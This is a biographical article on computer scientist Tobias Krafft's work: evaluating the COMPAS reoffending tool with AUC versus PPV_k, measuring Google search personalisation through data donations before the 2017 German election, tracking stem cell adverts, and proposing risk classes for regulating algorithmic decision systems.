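# Tobias Krafft: From Socioinformatics in Kaiserslautern to Trusted AI

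## Studies in Kaiserslautern and a thesis on predicting reoffending, 2011–2017

Tobias D. Krafft is a German computer scientist who works on how outsiders can check software that scores or classifies people when they cannot see inside it. He studied in Kaiserslautern, in south-west Germany, and later took his doctorate there under the computer scientist Katharina Zweig. He works under the name of the company Trusted AI. The bibliography *Tobias D. Krafft* lists at least twelve papers between 2017 and 2024, including a study of Google's search results and work on testing software for bias.

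### Socioinformatics and Katharina Zweig's group

According to the web page of Zweig's research group, Krafft took a bachelor's degree in computer science (2011–2015) and then a master's in socioinformatics (2015–2017). Socioinformatics is the study of how software and the society that uses it affect each other. The computer science department at RPTU, as the university is now called, opened its bachelor's and master's programmes in the subject in the winter of 2013/14, after Krafft had enrolled, and describes them as the first in Germany. The department gives as one example of the subject a 2012 research project that aimed to judge people's creditworthiness by their contacts on social networks. The institutes involved soon dropped the project because of strong public resistance.

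Students learn software engineering alongside empirical social research, psychology, game theory, ethics and law. To make room, the department left out some advanced mathematics, theoretical computer science and the technical basics of computers. It strengthened the formal side again in 2019, after Krafft had graduated.

When Krafft studied there, the university was called the Technische Universität (TU) Kaiserslautern. On 1 January 2023 it merged with the University of Landau to form the Rheinland-Pfälzische Technische Universität Kaiserslautern-Landau (RPTU), so older and newer documents use different names for the university. The programme continued after the merger, and RPTU (2026) issued new examination rules for the master's in June 2026.

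Zweig, who coordinated the programme, came to the subject from network analysis. Researchers there use many "centrality measures", formulas for how important a node is in a network. Each formula suits only certain kinds of flow through the network, so nobody can interpret the result without knowing what is flowing. Zweig began to ask more generally when a given measure supports a conclusion about the real world. She applied this question to data science, and in 2017 she renamed her group the Algorithm Accountability Lab to match its new work on the quality and fairness of decision software. Wiley Industry News' *Computer scientist at the University of Kaiserslautern in the Enquete Commission* (2018) records her appointment the following year to the German parliament's commission of inquiry on artificial intelligence. Krafft applied her question to the criminal courts in his master's thesis.

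### Software that predicts reoffending

An algorithmic decision-making (ADM) system is software that scores or classifies people or things, or prepares such decisions. Zweig (2019) names the same two operations in *Fragen und Lösungen zur ethischen Digitalisierung*. The tools that US courts use to predict reoffending do both. They compute a score for each offender, rank offenders by score and divide the ranking into risk classes, which a judge may consult when deciding on probation, for example.

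In *Qualitätsmaße binärer Klassifikatoren im Bereich kriminalprognostischer Instrumente der vierten Generation* ("Quality measures of binary classifiers in fourth-generation instruments for predicting crime"), Krafft (2017) traces the American interest in such tools to the cost of full prisons and to an accidental experiment. In 1966 New York State had to release Johnnie Baxstrom and 967 other supposedly dangerous offenders on formal legal grounds. The human forecasts had greatly overestimated the danger. After four years 14.2% of the offenders had reoffended, and only about 2.5% had committed a serious violent crime.

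The "fourth generation" in the title is a term from criminology, where authors sort prediction tools by age and design, though they divide the generations differently. The earliest tools were tables of risk factors. Ernest Burgess built one with 21 factors in 1928 from the files of 3,000 released offenders. A second generation added details of the person and the offence but left out any later change of character. Krafft, borrowing a phrase from the psychiatrist Volker Dittmann, writes that this made the offender a prisoner of his own biography. Tools of the 1990s added factors that can change, such as attitudes and social ties. Fourth-generation tools use more of these factors, and they also suggest treatment plans and predict whether a defendant will turn up in court.

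Krafft's example is COMPAS, which the US company Northpointe began to develop in 1998. Its core questionnaire has 137 questions. The software turns the answers into a raw score using a formula that the company keeps as a trade secret.

Because of that secrecy, outsiders can only use black-box analysis, which examines a system through its inputs and outputs, without access to its code or training data. The method comes from software testing, where the tester compares what a program returns with what it should return. ProPublica, a donor-funded US newsroom, studied COMPAS in 2016 and reported a drastic difference in how it treated Black and white defendants. Northpointe replied that it applied a different criterion of fairness. Krafft instead used ProPublica's published data to examine how good the predictions are and which metric to judge them by.

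### Two measures that can disagree

Northpointe advertised COMPAS with its AUC ("area under the curve"), the usual measure in the field. The AUC is the chance that the tool ranked a randomly chosen person who reoffended higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The curve plots, for every possible cut-off, the share of reoffenders above it against the share of non-reoffenders above it.

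Krafft contrasts this with the PPV_k, the share of true positives among the k cases ranked highest. He sets k to the number of people in the data who actually reoffended, so a perfect tool would fill the top k places with reoffenders and score 1. With k set this way, the PPV_k is also the share of all reoffenders whom the tool places in the top k. The number of reoffenders is known only in hindsight, so a judge would have to estimate it.

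Krafft argues for the PPV_k on the grounds that judges hardly ever face the choice that the AUC describes, between two offenders of whom exactly one will reoffend. A judge has to make a yes-or-no decision about one person. In his 2018 summary of the thesis, *Qualitätsmaße algorithmischer Entscheidungssysteme in der Kriminalprognostik*, Krafft supposes that judges follow an inner scale and draw a line on it. If so, what matters is who is above the line. This is plausible, but he offers it only as probable and cites no study of judges to support it.

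The two numbers can differ widely. In a group of 1,000 people, for example, 100 reoffend, so k is 100. A tool ranks 70 non-reoffenders first, then all 100 reoffenders, then the other 830 people. Every reoffender ranks above 830 of the 900 non-reoffenders, so the AUC is 830/900, or about 0.92. The 70 misranked people are a small share of the 900 non-reoffenders, but they fill most of the top 100 places. Only 30 of those places go to reoffenders, so the PPV_k is 0.30.

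Krafft works out the limits in general. The PPV_k fixes how many reoffenders are in the top k but is blind to the order inside the top k and to the order below it. Reshuffling people within either part therefore changes the AUC and leaves the PPV_k alone. Moving the reoffenders to the front of each part gives the highest possible AUC, and moving them to the back gives the lowest. If a is the PPV_k, k the number of reoffenders and m the number of non-reoffenders (with k no larger than m), then:

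- highest AUC = 1 − (1 − a)² · k/m
- lowest AUC = a · (1 − (1 − a) · k/m)

In the example, where a = 0.3 and k/m = 1/9, the AUC can be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.95 even though the top 100 contain the same 30 reoffenders.

Krafft reports gaps between the two measures of up to 0.75, and warns that a tool with an AUC of 0.75, which courts would accept, might have no reoffenders among its top k. His formula allows even larger gaps. If the tool in the example had ranked 100 non-reoffenders first instead of 70, its AUC would still be 0.89 and its PPV_k would be zero. The gap can come closer to 1 as reoffending becomes rarer. These are all constructed extremes, so they prove that a high AUC guarantees little about the top of the list but don't show how real tools behave.

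### What the COMPAS data showed

Krafft used ProPublica's records of people whom the sheriff's office of Broward County, Florida, had assessed with COMPAS in 2013 and 2014. He tested two COMPAS scales, one for reoffending of any kind and one for violent reoffending, each over two years.

| | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| People in the data | 11,777 | 12,526 |
| Reoffenders (= k) | 4,262 (36.2%) | 1,085 (8.7%) |
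| AUC | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Reoffenders among the top k | 2,260 | 220 |
| PPV_k | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Range of PPV_k possible at that AUC | 0.26–0.79 | 0–0.70 |
| Reoffenders in the "high risk" class | 57.8% | 17.8% |

Krafft calls the gap between AUC and PPV_k on the violence scale, which he rounds to 0.48, alarming. Subtracting the two makes his case look somewhat stronger than it is, because a tool that guesses at random scores an AUC of about 0.5 on any data, while its PPV_k equals the share of reoffenders in the population, here 8.7%. Compared with random guessing, the violence scale more than doubles the hit rate, while the general scale raises its own by less than half. Much of the larger gap comes from the rarity of violent crime, and Krafft does note that a low base rate makes the task harder. The two AUC values are practically the same, yet roughly one in two people at the top of the general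 list reoffended, against one in five at the top of the violence list. This simpler comparison is not affected by the objection and matters more to a court.

A judge sees neither number. Northpointe sorted a reference group of 7,381 people by raw score and divided it into ten equal parts. It labels anyone whose score falls in parts 8 to 10 as high risk, so "high" means high compared with that group. In Broward County, the data recorded no violent offence within the two years for more than four out of five people labelled high risk for violence. A judge who took the label as a forecast would have been wrong about most of them. In the example of the 1,000 people, if the top 100 were labelled high risk, the same judge would be wrong about 70 of them, even though the tool's AUC is 0.92.

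Printing the true percentage beside the label would help, but it would still describe a group. In *Dringend gesucht*, slides from January 2018, Zweig imagines three classes with reoffending rates of 75, 50 and 25%. For a man in the first class, the 75 means that of 100 people whom the software treats as just like him, 75 reoffend. She calls this algorithmic *Sippenhaftung*, the punishment of a whole clan for one member's deed, except that the man has never met this clan. German law requires criminal courts to judge the individual case. Maschke (2008), whom Krafft cites, holds that statistical methods cannot in principle meet this requirement. In 2017 German courts relied on individual reports by human experts and used no ADM systems for these forecasts.

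The AUC still has advantages. It needs no cut-off, and it does not depend on how common reoffending is, so researchers can use it to compare tools from different places. The PPV_k of 0.53 from Broward County would mean little in a county where one person in ten reoffends. Andrew Bradley, whose 1997 study of learning algorithms Krafft discusses at length, judged the AUC one of the best single-number measures. Krafft accepts these advantages but objects to using the AUC as the only measure. He also objects to the low standard in criminal justice, where researchers accept values of 0.65 to 0.75, while medical researchers speak of good performance from 0.80.

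Krafft also does not want the PPV_k to be used alone. His conclusion refers to critics of that practice in breast-cancer screening, where the measure is common. Neither the AUC nor the PPV_k shows whether the predicted probabilities are too high or too low. A tool that gave every reoffender a 10% risk and everyone else 9% would have a perfect AUC, and Krafft concedes that the PPV_k would not reveal the error.

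He admits that his evidence is narrow, covering one tool in one county. He could not establish how the sheriff's office defined reoffending, or whether some people had spent part of the two years in jail. These gaps don't affect the mathematics, but they limit what can be concluded from the percentages. His demands are correspondingly general. He wants a public debate before any German court adopts such software, enough disclosure by vendors for independent checks, and state money for research, since the dispute over COMPAS had depended on a single newsroom's initiative.

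### The FIfF prize

The thesis is dated 12 May 2017, though Krafft dates it to June. Its examiners were Zweig and Nicholas Diakopoulos, who had written a report on how journalists can investigate black boxes. Later that year, the thesis won first prize in the student awards of FIfF, an association of computer scientists concerned with peace and social responsibility.

Hügel (2017), a member of the four-person jury, explains in *Laudatio für den 1. Preis* why it unanimously awarded Krafft's thesis first prize. The jury considered the subject topical and important to society, the work interdisciplinary, and the results important to the debate about rights and security. It also went further than Krafft, who had asked for caution and debate. The jurors thought that nobody could responsibly leave decisions in criminal justice entirely to machines, and that the authorities should not do so.

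The jury's one complaint was about the word "algorithm". Hügel objected that a tool like COMPAS combines many pieces of software and has no single, defined algorithm, and suggested the term "software decision systems" instead. The jury found the usage problematic for theoretical reasons and for reasons of responsibility, which in its view a machine can never bear. Krafft kept the term, and "ADM systems" still appears in the title of a paper he published in 2024.

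## Measuring Google with donated search results, 2017–2021

For his thesis on COMPAS, Krafft could use records that ProPublica had published. Nobody outside Google had comparable records of search results, because each user sees only their own. In 2017 Krafft and his colleagues asked the public to supply theirs. They named the project #Datenspende, German for "data donation". In a data donation, volunteers let a program collect what an online service shows them and send it to researchers.

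### The filter bubble claim

The internet activist Eli Pariser described the "filter bubble" in a 2011 book. Two of his friends had searched Google for "BP" during the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill and received very different results. Pariser feared that software that picks content to match each person's earlier views would leave people with separate sets of facts.

In *What did you see?*, Krafft, Gamer and Zweig (2019) break the filter bubble theory into four conditions. The software must personalise, the results of different groups must hardly overlap, the content must be political and one-sided, and people must rarely use other sources. The project set out to measure the first condition. As AlgorithmWatch (2018) argued in an interim report, there is no basis for a filter bubble if many users almost always get the same results. The test can therefore provide evidence against the theory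 but cannot confirm it, because different results may still be politically alike.

Six of Germany's state media authorities, which supervise private broadcasters, paid for the project: those of Bavaria, Berlin-Brandenburg, Hesse, Rhineland-Palatinate, Saarland and Saxony. Uwe Conradt, the head of the Saarland authority, had suggested it. The news site Spiegel Online was the media partner and helped find volunteers. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that Zweig had co-founded, was also a partner, according to the science news service idw. Krafft analysed the data with Zweig and Michael Gamer, a colleague in her group.

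### What the plug-in did

Volunteers installed a plug-in in Chrome or Firefox. It ignored their own searches and ran a fixed set of searches in their browser, using their settings and, if they were logged in, their Google account. Every donor's browser therefore sent Google the same searches at about the same time. The team published the source code so that anyone could check what the plug-in did.

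The plug-in searched for the names of seven parties and nine leading politicians at midnight and every four hours after that. If the browser was closed at one of those times, the plug-in ran the search when the browser was next opened. It entered each name in Google Search and Google News and sent the first page of results to a server, along with the user's approximate location, browser language and login status.

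The analysis covers the five weeks before the federal election of 24 September 2017. Few people had their browsers open at night or at weekends, so the team kept only the searches at noon, 4 pm and 8 pm on weekdays and on the election weekend, which left 81 search times. *What did you see?* (Krafft, Gamer and Zweig, 2018), the English version of the final report, reports more than 8 million records, each a single link in a single list of results. After cleaning, there were about 3.6 million records from Google Search and 5.6 million from Google News.

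The 2018 report counts "more than 1,500" donors, while the abstract of the 2019 article counts more than 4,000. The larger figure comes from 4,384 installations of the plug-in. The first Firefox version gave all its users the same identification number, so the team could not tell them apart and discarded their data, which removed 34% of the links from Google Search. After further cleaning, 1,705 users remained in the report's search data and 1,759 in the article's. These counts differ because the two publications filter out foreign-language results differently. The findings are based on these smaller groups, of whom about 500 sent data on a typical day.

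### Comparing two lists

Suppose that two donors search for the same politician and, to keep things short, get five links each:

| Position | Donor A | Donor B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Personal website | Personal website |
| 2 | Wikipedia | Local party branch |
| 3 | Facebook | Wikipedia |
| 4 | Newspaper | Facebook |
| 5 | Parliament | Newspaper |

The simplest measure counts the links that appear in both lists, here four. Krafft and his co-authors subtract this number from the length of the list and call the result, here one, the room for personalisation. It is an upper limit on personalisation, because the link that differs may not depend on who is searching. Here that link is for a local branch, which Google may show to everyone in the town.

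A second measure compares the lists position by position. The lists from donors A and B match only at the top, because one extra link has pushed everything else down. Kendall's τ avoids this problem by comparing only the order of the shared links. The four shared links form six pairs, and τ is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in reversed order, divided by six. Here all six pairs are in the same order, so τ is 1. If donor B had Facebook above Wikipedia, τ would be (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

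Krafft and colleagues compared every pair of lists for the same name and search time, roughly 29,000 pairs each time. For the politicians, two donors shared on average 7.2 to 8.1 of about 9 links, so one or two links could have been personalized. For the parties, that number ranged from two (AfD) to almost four (CSU). Google News showed 20 links for most names, and usually only one to three of them differed.

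The order of the links looks less uniform. In the 2019 article, two lists for the same party had different links at the top in 11% of cases, at the fourth position in 72% and at the tenth in 89%. Much of this variation probably comes from the shifting seen in the example, since the average τ was mostly above 0.7 for parties and 0.8 for politicians. But people click far more on the first links than on later ones, so a shift from second place to sixth can matter even if both donors receive the link.

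The article's fourth measure is the longest common subsequence, the longest series of links that both lists contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. Its values are hard to reconcile with the other results. They average 3 to 5 links for the politicians, but lists that share seven or eight links in nearly the same order should have a longer common series. The values would better fit an unbroken run of identical links. The main conclusion does not depend on them.

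### Separating language and region from the person

Krafft and colleagues call a difference regional if Google makes the same selection for a whole city or state, and personal if it does so for one person or household. To separate the two, they narrowed the data in steps. They first kept only lists in which Google had labelled news with German publication times, then only those from Berlin, the one city with enough donors. Finally, they checked the 3,793 different web addresses in the Berlin data by hand and removed the regional ones. The table gives the average number of links that two donors did not share.

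| Search term | All | German | Berlin | Berlin, regional links removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfD | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Greens | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| CDU | 3.6 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| CSU | 4.4 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Die Linke | 3.3 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| FDP | 3.3 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| SPD | 2.8 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Nine politicians | 1.1–2.0 | 0.5–1.4 | 0.4–1.1 | 0.4–1.1 |

Language explains about half of the difference for the AfD, and region explains almost none of it. The team found only six web domains belonging to the AfD, compared with 1,043 for the SPD, so Google had few local AfD pages to show. For the Greens, region explains most of the difference.

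The last column makes the result look slightly better than it is, because removing links also shortens the lists. An average Berlin list for the Greens shrinks from 9.0 links to 5.6. Even so, the unshared part falls from 19% to 11%. For the CSU it stays at about 30%, so the article's remark that only regionalisation seems to exist goes too far for that party. The CSU stands for election only in Bavaria, and the 2018 report mentions that its search results included many news articles that overlapped less. The Berlin figures come from only 177 users, or about 16 lists per comparison.

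A few lists had almost nothing in common with the others. A donor near Paris who searched for "AfD" received pages about French organisations with the same initials, and "CSU" brought up Colorado State University. Some donors in Kaiserslautern received partly English or Russian results. The team could produce similar lists by changing the search language in a Google account, and thought this setting was the most likely cause. They found no difference in political slant in the cases they checked by hand. They still regarded these groups as the closest thing to a filter bubble in the data, and asked what news immigrants in Germany should see.

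### How much the result proves

The averages are good evidence against the strong version of Pariser's claim, that each user lives in an information world of their own. Correcting most of the technical flaws would strengthen that evidence. Google's responses can vary with small delays and with earlier searches, and the team could not remove this noise. It adds differences unrelated to the user, so the true room for personalisation is probably smaller than measured.

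A more serious problem is that the donors were volunteers. Many had presumably read about the project on Spiegel Online, and people with similar habits might get similar results even from a search engine that personalises heavily. Krafft and his co-authors concede that the sample is not representative but don't expect a representative one to change much. They point out that the English-language lists resembled each other even though the users lived in several countries. This is weak evidence, because the lists came from a handful of people who had all joined a German research project.

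The plug-in also recorded whether users were logged in to Google, which would have allowed a better test. The researchers expected logged-in users to receive more personalised results, but neither publication compares the two groups. The researchers also lacked a neutral search for comparison, like the one Hannak and colleagues ran in 2013 and compared with the results of 200 Google users.

The search terms matter too. Someone who searches for a politician's name usually wants that politician's website, Wikipedia entry or social media accounts, so there is little reason to show different people different links. Alexander Gauland of the AfD had no social media accounts of his own, and news articles appeared instead. Only 9% of pairs received the same links for him, against 45% for the Green politician Katrin Göring-Eckardt. This suggests that results for a topic, such as immigration, could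 vary more. But results for the AfD itself were also mostly news and varied little once language differences were excluded, so the pattern is uncertain.

The team also left out the "top stories", the box of up to three news items above the ordinary links, because Google did not show it in every list, which made the lists hard to compare. About 90% of lists had the box, and it is the first thing a user sees. Finally, the data cover only five weeks of one campaign. Krafft and colleagues limit their findings to that period and those search terms, and recommend the plug-in as a cheap way to repeat the measurement. The 2019 article makes the stronger claim that Google has "switched off" a pillar of the filter bubble theory. The study measured how similar the results were and contains no evidence of any decision by Google.

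### DuckDuckGo's study and later research

In December 2018 DuckDuckGo, a search engine that competes with Google and advertises its privacy, published what looks like the opposite result. Its *Measuring the "Filter Bubble"* describes the bubble as the manipulation of search results with personal data. According to Search Engine Land's *DuckDuckGo study says Google search personalization perpetuating 'filter bubble'*, 87 adults in the United States searched for "gun control", "immigration" and "vaccinations" at the same time on 24 June 2018. Most saw results that nobody else saw, even when logged out and in private browsing mode.

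The two studies disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they count different things. A list is unique if a single link differs or two links swap places. By this standard, well over half of the German donors also had a list for the CDU that nobody else had at that moment, since only 0.15% of pairs received identical lists in the same order. Yet donors shared, on average, more than five of nine links with one another. The results in DuckDuckGo's study also overlapped. According to TechNewsWorld, DuckDuckGo counted 19 different domains for "gun control", 15 for "immigration" and 22 for "vaccinations", after treating all local domains as one. A page has about ten ordinary links, so all 87 participants together saw only one and a half to a little over two times as many domains as a single page has links.

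DuckDuckGo concluded that private browsing gives almost no protection from the filter bubble. A simpler explanation is that most of the variation did not come from personal profiles. Google's spokesman Danny Sullivan attributed the variation to location, language, device and timing, and said that personalisation was very limited. Both companies had a commercial interest in their conclusions. The American study used topics instead of names, but its three searches and 87 participants are too few to make up for the lack of topic searches in #Datenspende.

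Later work has shifted attention from what Google shows to what people choose. Rutgers' *Are Search Engines Bursting the Filter Bubble?* describes a study by researchers from Rutgers, Stanford and Northeastern universities, who recruited 1,021 people during the US elections of 2018 and 2020. A browser extension recorded the Google results that participants received in their everyday searches and what they went on to read. The participants engaged with more partisan news than Google had shown them. This agrees with the German result that the search engine was not the main source of division. Recording everyday searches also avoids the problem of fixed search terms, but it does not establish how much Google personalises results, because people who type different queries get different results anyway.

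### Adverts for stem cell treatments

Krafft's next data donation dealt with advertising. EuroStemCell, an EU-funded project, informs the public about stem cell research. Its digital manager Anna Couturier, also a doctoral student at the University of Edinburgh, had noticed that clinics were using Google to advertise unproven treatments to people with serious illnesses. She approached the Kaiserslautern group in the summer of 2019. Before the study could begin, Google announced that it would ban such adverts, including those for most stem cell therapy (Yeager, *Google Bans Ads for Experimental Medical Treatments*, September 2019). The ban took effect on 1 October, and the study became a check on whether Google enforced it.

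Martin Reber wrote the plug-in for his master's thesis. Reber (2020) explains in *Abusive Advertising* that Couturier and Krafft were in charge of the study design and data collection. Krafft and Zweig examined the thesis, and Krafft co-authored the conference paper that followed, *Data Donations for Mapping Risk in Google Search of Health Queries* (Reber, Krafft and colleagues, 2020).

The design resembled that of #Datenspende, with a search every four hours and another whenever the browser started. EuroStemCell gives "Stem cell treatment costs" as an example search term. New participants stated in a short survey whether they were affected by Parkinson's disease, multiple sclerosis or diabetes, and the server sorted them by illness and country. People with none of these illnesses formed control groups. The team also rented 13 servers in Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States to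 run the same searches without a human user.

Between 30 September 2019 and 11 February 2020, the plug-in collected 21,188 adverts from about 285 advertisers. Couturier sorted the advertisers by the risk they posed to patients, which she calls a rough first pass in a note in Reber's thesis. Many advertisers were harmless, such as the charity Parkinson's UK. The third most frequent advertiser was a clinic network called Swiss Medica, which promised "Treatment for 60 diseases" and "No side effects". Its adverts were still appearing in February, four months after the ban, which shows that Google had not fully enforced its rule.

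The study is not enough to show that the ban had no effect, because it began one day before the ban and so has almost no earlier data for comparison. Reber and colleagues stress that the rate of stem cell adverts did not fall during the study, but the data would look much the same if Google had removed most of the adverts on 1 October.

The team's second question was whether Google showed more adverts to patients. Patients and carers in the Parkinson's groups received on average 0.76 adverts per search, the control group 0.10 and the servers 0.05. The team suggests that Google's advertising system may already have identified vulnerable people as a target. A simpler possible explanation is that adverts differ between countries, and the patients were grouped by country while the controls came from anywhere. Adverts for prescription drugs, the second-largest source, appeared only in the United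 States. The share of problematic adverts did not differ significantly between the groups, and Reber leaves the question open in his thesis.

The main difficulty was recruiting participants. #Datenspende had the support of a large news site and reached 4,384 installations. This study had the support of patient groups and research clinics, but only 138 participants registered, not counting the servers, and 78 of them sent data. About 20 of those supplied three quarters of the human donations. People with Parkinson's are on average over 60 at diagnosis, and recruitment events led to more conversations than installations. The servers sent 64% of all the data, which made up for some of the shortfall but could not replace data from patients.

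Google blocked requests from a server in Dallas and asked other servers to prove they were human. Several crashed under the load, and attackers tried to guess the passwords of almost all the servers. The volunteers' browsers were more dependable than expected in one respect, since most of their data arrived when the volunteers opened them rather than at the scheduled hours.

Reber classified these problems using a model of black-box analysis that Krafft was then preparing for publication. Some of them came from decisions about what to store. EuroStemCell had told volunteers that the plug-in would record whether they were logged in to Google, but Reber writes that the team left this out to protect privacy, and so could not examine how being logged in affected the adverts. The plug-in also saved only selected parts of each results page. Many adverts used coded links that soon expired, so by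 the time of the analysis nobody could follow them to see who had paid for the adverts. Reber recommends that future studies save the unfiltered data and record the page behind each advert while the link still works.

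## A proposal to regulate decision systems by risk, 2018–2020

Krafft's work on COMPAS and Google had shown that outsiders can learn a good deal about software without seeing its code. In *Wie Gesellschaft algorithmischen Entscheidungen auf den Zahn fühlen kann* ("How society can probe algorithmic decisions"), Krafft and Zweig (2018) recommend this method, black-box analysis, to the public but hold that it is not enough for ADM systems that the state uses. The chapter appeared in a collection on algorithms in government from the Competence Centre for Public IT at Fraunhofer FOKUS, a research institute in Berlin.

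### Where black-box analysis falls short

Krafft and Zweig do not see publishing the code as the obvious alternative. After Google's founders described PageRank, their method for ranking web pages, in 1998, website owners soon learned to exploit it by building networks of pages that linked to each other, hiding popular search terms on their sites and buying links from trusted sites. Testing a system using only its inputs and outputs avoids this risk because the code does not have to be published.

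But such a tester can judge a prediction only if the outcome later becomes known, as it does with reoffending. Nobody knows the correct search results for a given user, so #Datenspende could measure how much the lists differed but not how good they were.

Courts were already using COMPAS when ProPublica and Krafft examined its predictions. Krafft and Zweig argue that when the state uses public money to pay for a system, the system must meet a high standard from the start, and the public should not have to discover its failings. They therefore ask for a standardised process to assure quality during development and keep evaluating the system in use. They do not say who would run this process or what result would stop a purchase. They also call for more research and better public information. They cite a US study in which more than 60% of Facebook users did not know that software selects their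 news feed, but note that it had only 40 participants.

In the same volume, Zweig and Krafft (2018) argue in *Fairness und Qualität algorithmischer Entscheidungen* that society, rather than engineers alone, should choose how to measure fairness. ProPublica had looked at which group bore more of the false alarms from COMPAS, while the tool's maker had looked at whether the same risk class meant the same reoffending rate in every group. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues had proved that a tool usually cannot satisfy both demands if the groups reoffend at different rates. No calculation can decide which kind of fairness matters more, so Zweig and Krafft want the debate to reach beyond a small team of computer scientists.

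### The terms of the vzbv report

The Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) published a more detailed proposal by Krafft and Zweig (2019), *Transparenz und Nachvollziehbarkeit algorithmenbasierter Entscheidungsprozesse*, on 22 January 2019. They specify that the algorithm in an ADM system turns information about consumers into a single number, such as a credit rating or one of the 39 no-claims classes in German car insurance. They concentrate on systems that learn their rules from data. They count the training data, the resulting statistical model and the quality measure as parts of such a system, so an inspector who receives only the finished program sees only part of the system.

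They separate two demands that people often confuse in public debate. Transparency means that the operator gives information, such as where its data come from. *Nachvollziehbarkeit*, roughly "verifiability", means that an inspector can check this information, which may require access to the data themselves. In each case someone must also decide who receives the information, because people who know the rules can manipulate their scores.

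The proposal calls for a "socioinformatic analysis" of the system and the people around it before anyone judges the risk. The analyst first lists everyone who could suffer, cause, increase or reduce harm, and then considers how they will react to the system. One example is airline seating. In a survey, 35% of Ryanair customers who did not pay extra sat apart from their group, compared with 18% on average. A Royal Aeronautical Society study of evacuations showed that this is a safety risk as well as an annoyance, because separated families move towards each other, sometimes against the escape route, and slow everyone down.

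### Two axes

Krafft and Zweig place each use of a system on a risk matrix. The horizontal axis is the harm that wrong decisions could do, including the harm to all the individuals concerned and any harm to society beyond that sum. A false news story in one person's feed does that person little harm, but the same story in millions of feeds can damage trust in democracy.

The vertical axis shows how easily people can get a second decision. They may be able to switch to another provider, or contest the result and have a human correct it. Some German states check income tax returns automatically. Taxpayers there cannot choose another tax office, but they can object and have a human official review the return, which lowers the risk.

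Product recommendations in online shops are at the top left of the matrix because they cause little harm and users can easily switch to another system. At the bottom right is the "Citizen Score", which, according to the proposal, China was expected to introduce from 2020. It would affect travel and careers, and citizens would have no alternative to it.

A system's position on the matrix can change even if its code stays the same. YouTube's autoplay function picks the next video both for adults, who can reject it, and for toddlers, who cannot. Software that recommends clothes could also recommend untested medical treatments to vulnerable people, and in that case the proposal suggests considering whether to do without learning systems altogether. Krafft's study of stem cell adverts began eight months later. Car insurers that set premiums by monitoring how customers drive pose a limited risk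 as long as drivers can choose an ordinary policy. According to the proposal, if that choice disappeared, a new assessment might lead to demands for a ban.

### Five classes of duties

The position on the matrix determines the class. Each class up to 3 includes the duties of the classes below it.

| Class | Example | What the operator must disclose | What inspectors must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
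| 0 | Clothing adverts | Nothing | Investigate if they suspect harm |
| 1 | Google's search engine | Quality measure and result; learning method; role of the system in the decision | Test the system as a black box through an interface |
| 2 | Job adverts | Features used for training and as input, and their source | Recalculate the stated quality |
| 3 | Election adverts | Full details for checking data, training and decisions | Examine the training data; repeat the training or audit the code; follow the decisions |
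| 4 | Citizen Score, judging by its position | – | – (no learning systems allowed) |

As a rule of thumb outside the two axes, a system belongs in at least class 1 if it serves a decision process subject to legal requirements.

Black-box analysis, which the 2018 chapter had described as insufficient for the state, is thus the lowest form of permanent control. Class 2 also covers the data, because a model can learn misleading patterns from them. The Canadian company Winterlight Labs sold a test for early signs of Alzheimer's and other diseases. Its software had learned from native English speakers with a particular dialect, and it treated pauses before an answer as a sign of illness. It therefore wrongly flagged people who paused because they knew English less well.

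In class 3, an inspector must be able to repeat the training, which requires the data and settings such as the number of layers in a neural network. The alternative is to audit a certified copy of the code, but an operator can easily make code unreadable. The tax software that France published in 2017 had more than 17,000 variables and was written in a home-made programming language. It came without the compiler that turns it into a working program, so participants in a hackathon had to write one.

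Class 3 also permits only methods whose decisions can be explained. Linear regression, logistic regression and single decision trees qualify if the data do not have too many features. Neural networks did not qualify, given the state of research in 2019. The rule is severe because it could force an operator to replace a more accurate system with a simpler one.

The paper's overview allows an exception for class 4 if the overall benefit is demonstrably high enough, but the section on class 4 mentions none.

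### From clothing adverts to job adverts

The same kind of recommendation software can choose adverts for clothes and for jobs. A shopper who sees the wrong dress loses a few seconds and can go to another shop, so Krafft and Zweig put clothing adverts in class 0, where the operator does not have to disclose any information. If the software seemed to be showing more expensive goods to one group, inspectors would compare the average prices shown to each group and check whether the gap was larger than chance would produce.

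Job adverts on the website Stepstone go into class 2, mainly because the software might show some jobs only to young people, which could be illegal age discrimination. The operator would have to provide the information listed for class 1, open an interface for tests and name the personal features that the software uses. Inspectors could then check those features for age, sex and obvious substitutes, such as purchases of shaving products. They would also need the system's results in a form that lets them recalculate its quality. The authors knew of no publication in which Stepstone disclosed its input data or its quality measure.

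They justify class 2 almost entirely by the possible harm. The vertical axis fits this case poorly. Job seekers can change websites about as easily as shoppers can, but they may never learn that they have a reason to, because they can't see which adverts they were not shown. The axis captures whether people can correct a mistake, on the assumption that they notice it.

The proposal assumes the worst case where information about a system is scarce, which can also raise the system's class and so gives companies a reason to allow inspection. It puts Google's search engine in class 1 for filter bubbles because #Datenspende had found little personalisation. Facebook's news feed goes into class 2 because technical obstacles and data protection make a similar study almost impossible.

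The authors gave Google a low rating on the condition that tests continue to find little personalisation among representative users and for very different searches. #Datenspende had covered neither, so the rating is less secure than it looks. Google also did not fully meet the duties of class 1. It had published more than 150 pages of instructions for the people who rate its results, but it kept their ratings secret and said almost nothing about its learning method.

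### Objections to the classes

People with different interests will place the same system differently in the matrix. Krafft and Zweig concede that the Chinese government would put the Citizen Score much further left, because it would expect large benefits. They propose workshops in which all the important parties place a system together and largely agree by the end. These would expose disagreements, but a company gains from a low class while consumer groups may want a high one, and Krafft and Zweig offer no rule for resolving a deadlock. They also give no measurable boundary between classes. They report that five classes had proved stable in discussions with experts, and most urgently recommend testing whether the matrix is useful.

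The Gesellschaft für Informatik, Germany's computer science association, had called for broader controls that would require operators to register all ADM systems. Krafft and Zweig see no general need for registration in class 0 and would consider it from class 3 upwards, because they want each duty to apply to as few systems as possible and don't want costs to deter innovation. Without a register, however, an authority would first have to find out which systems exist.

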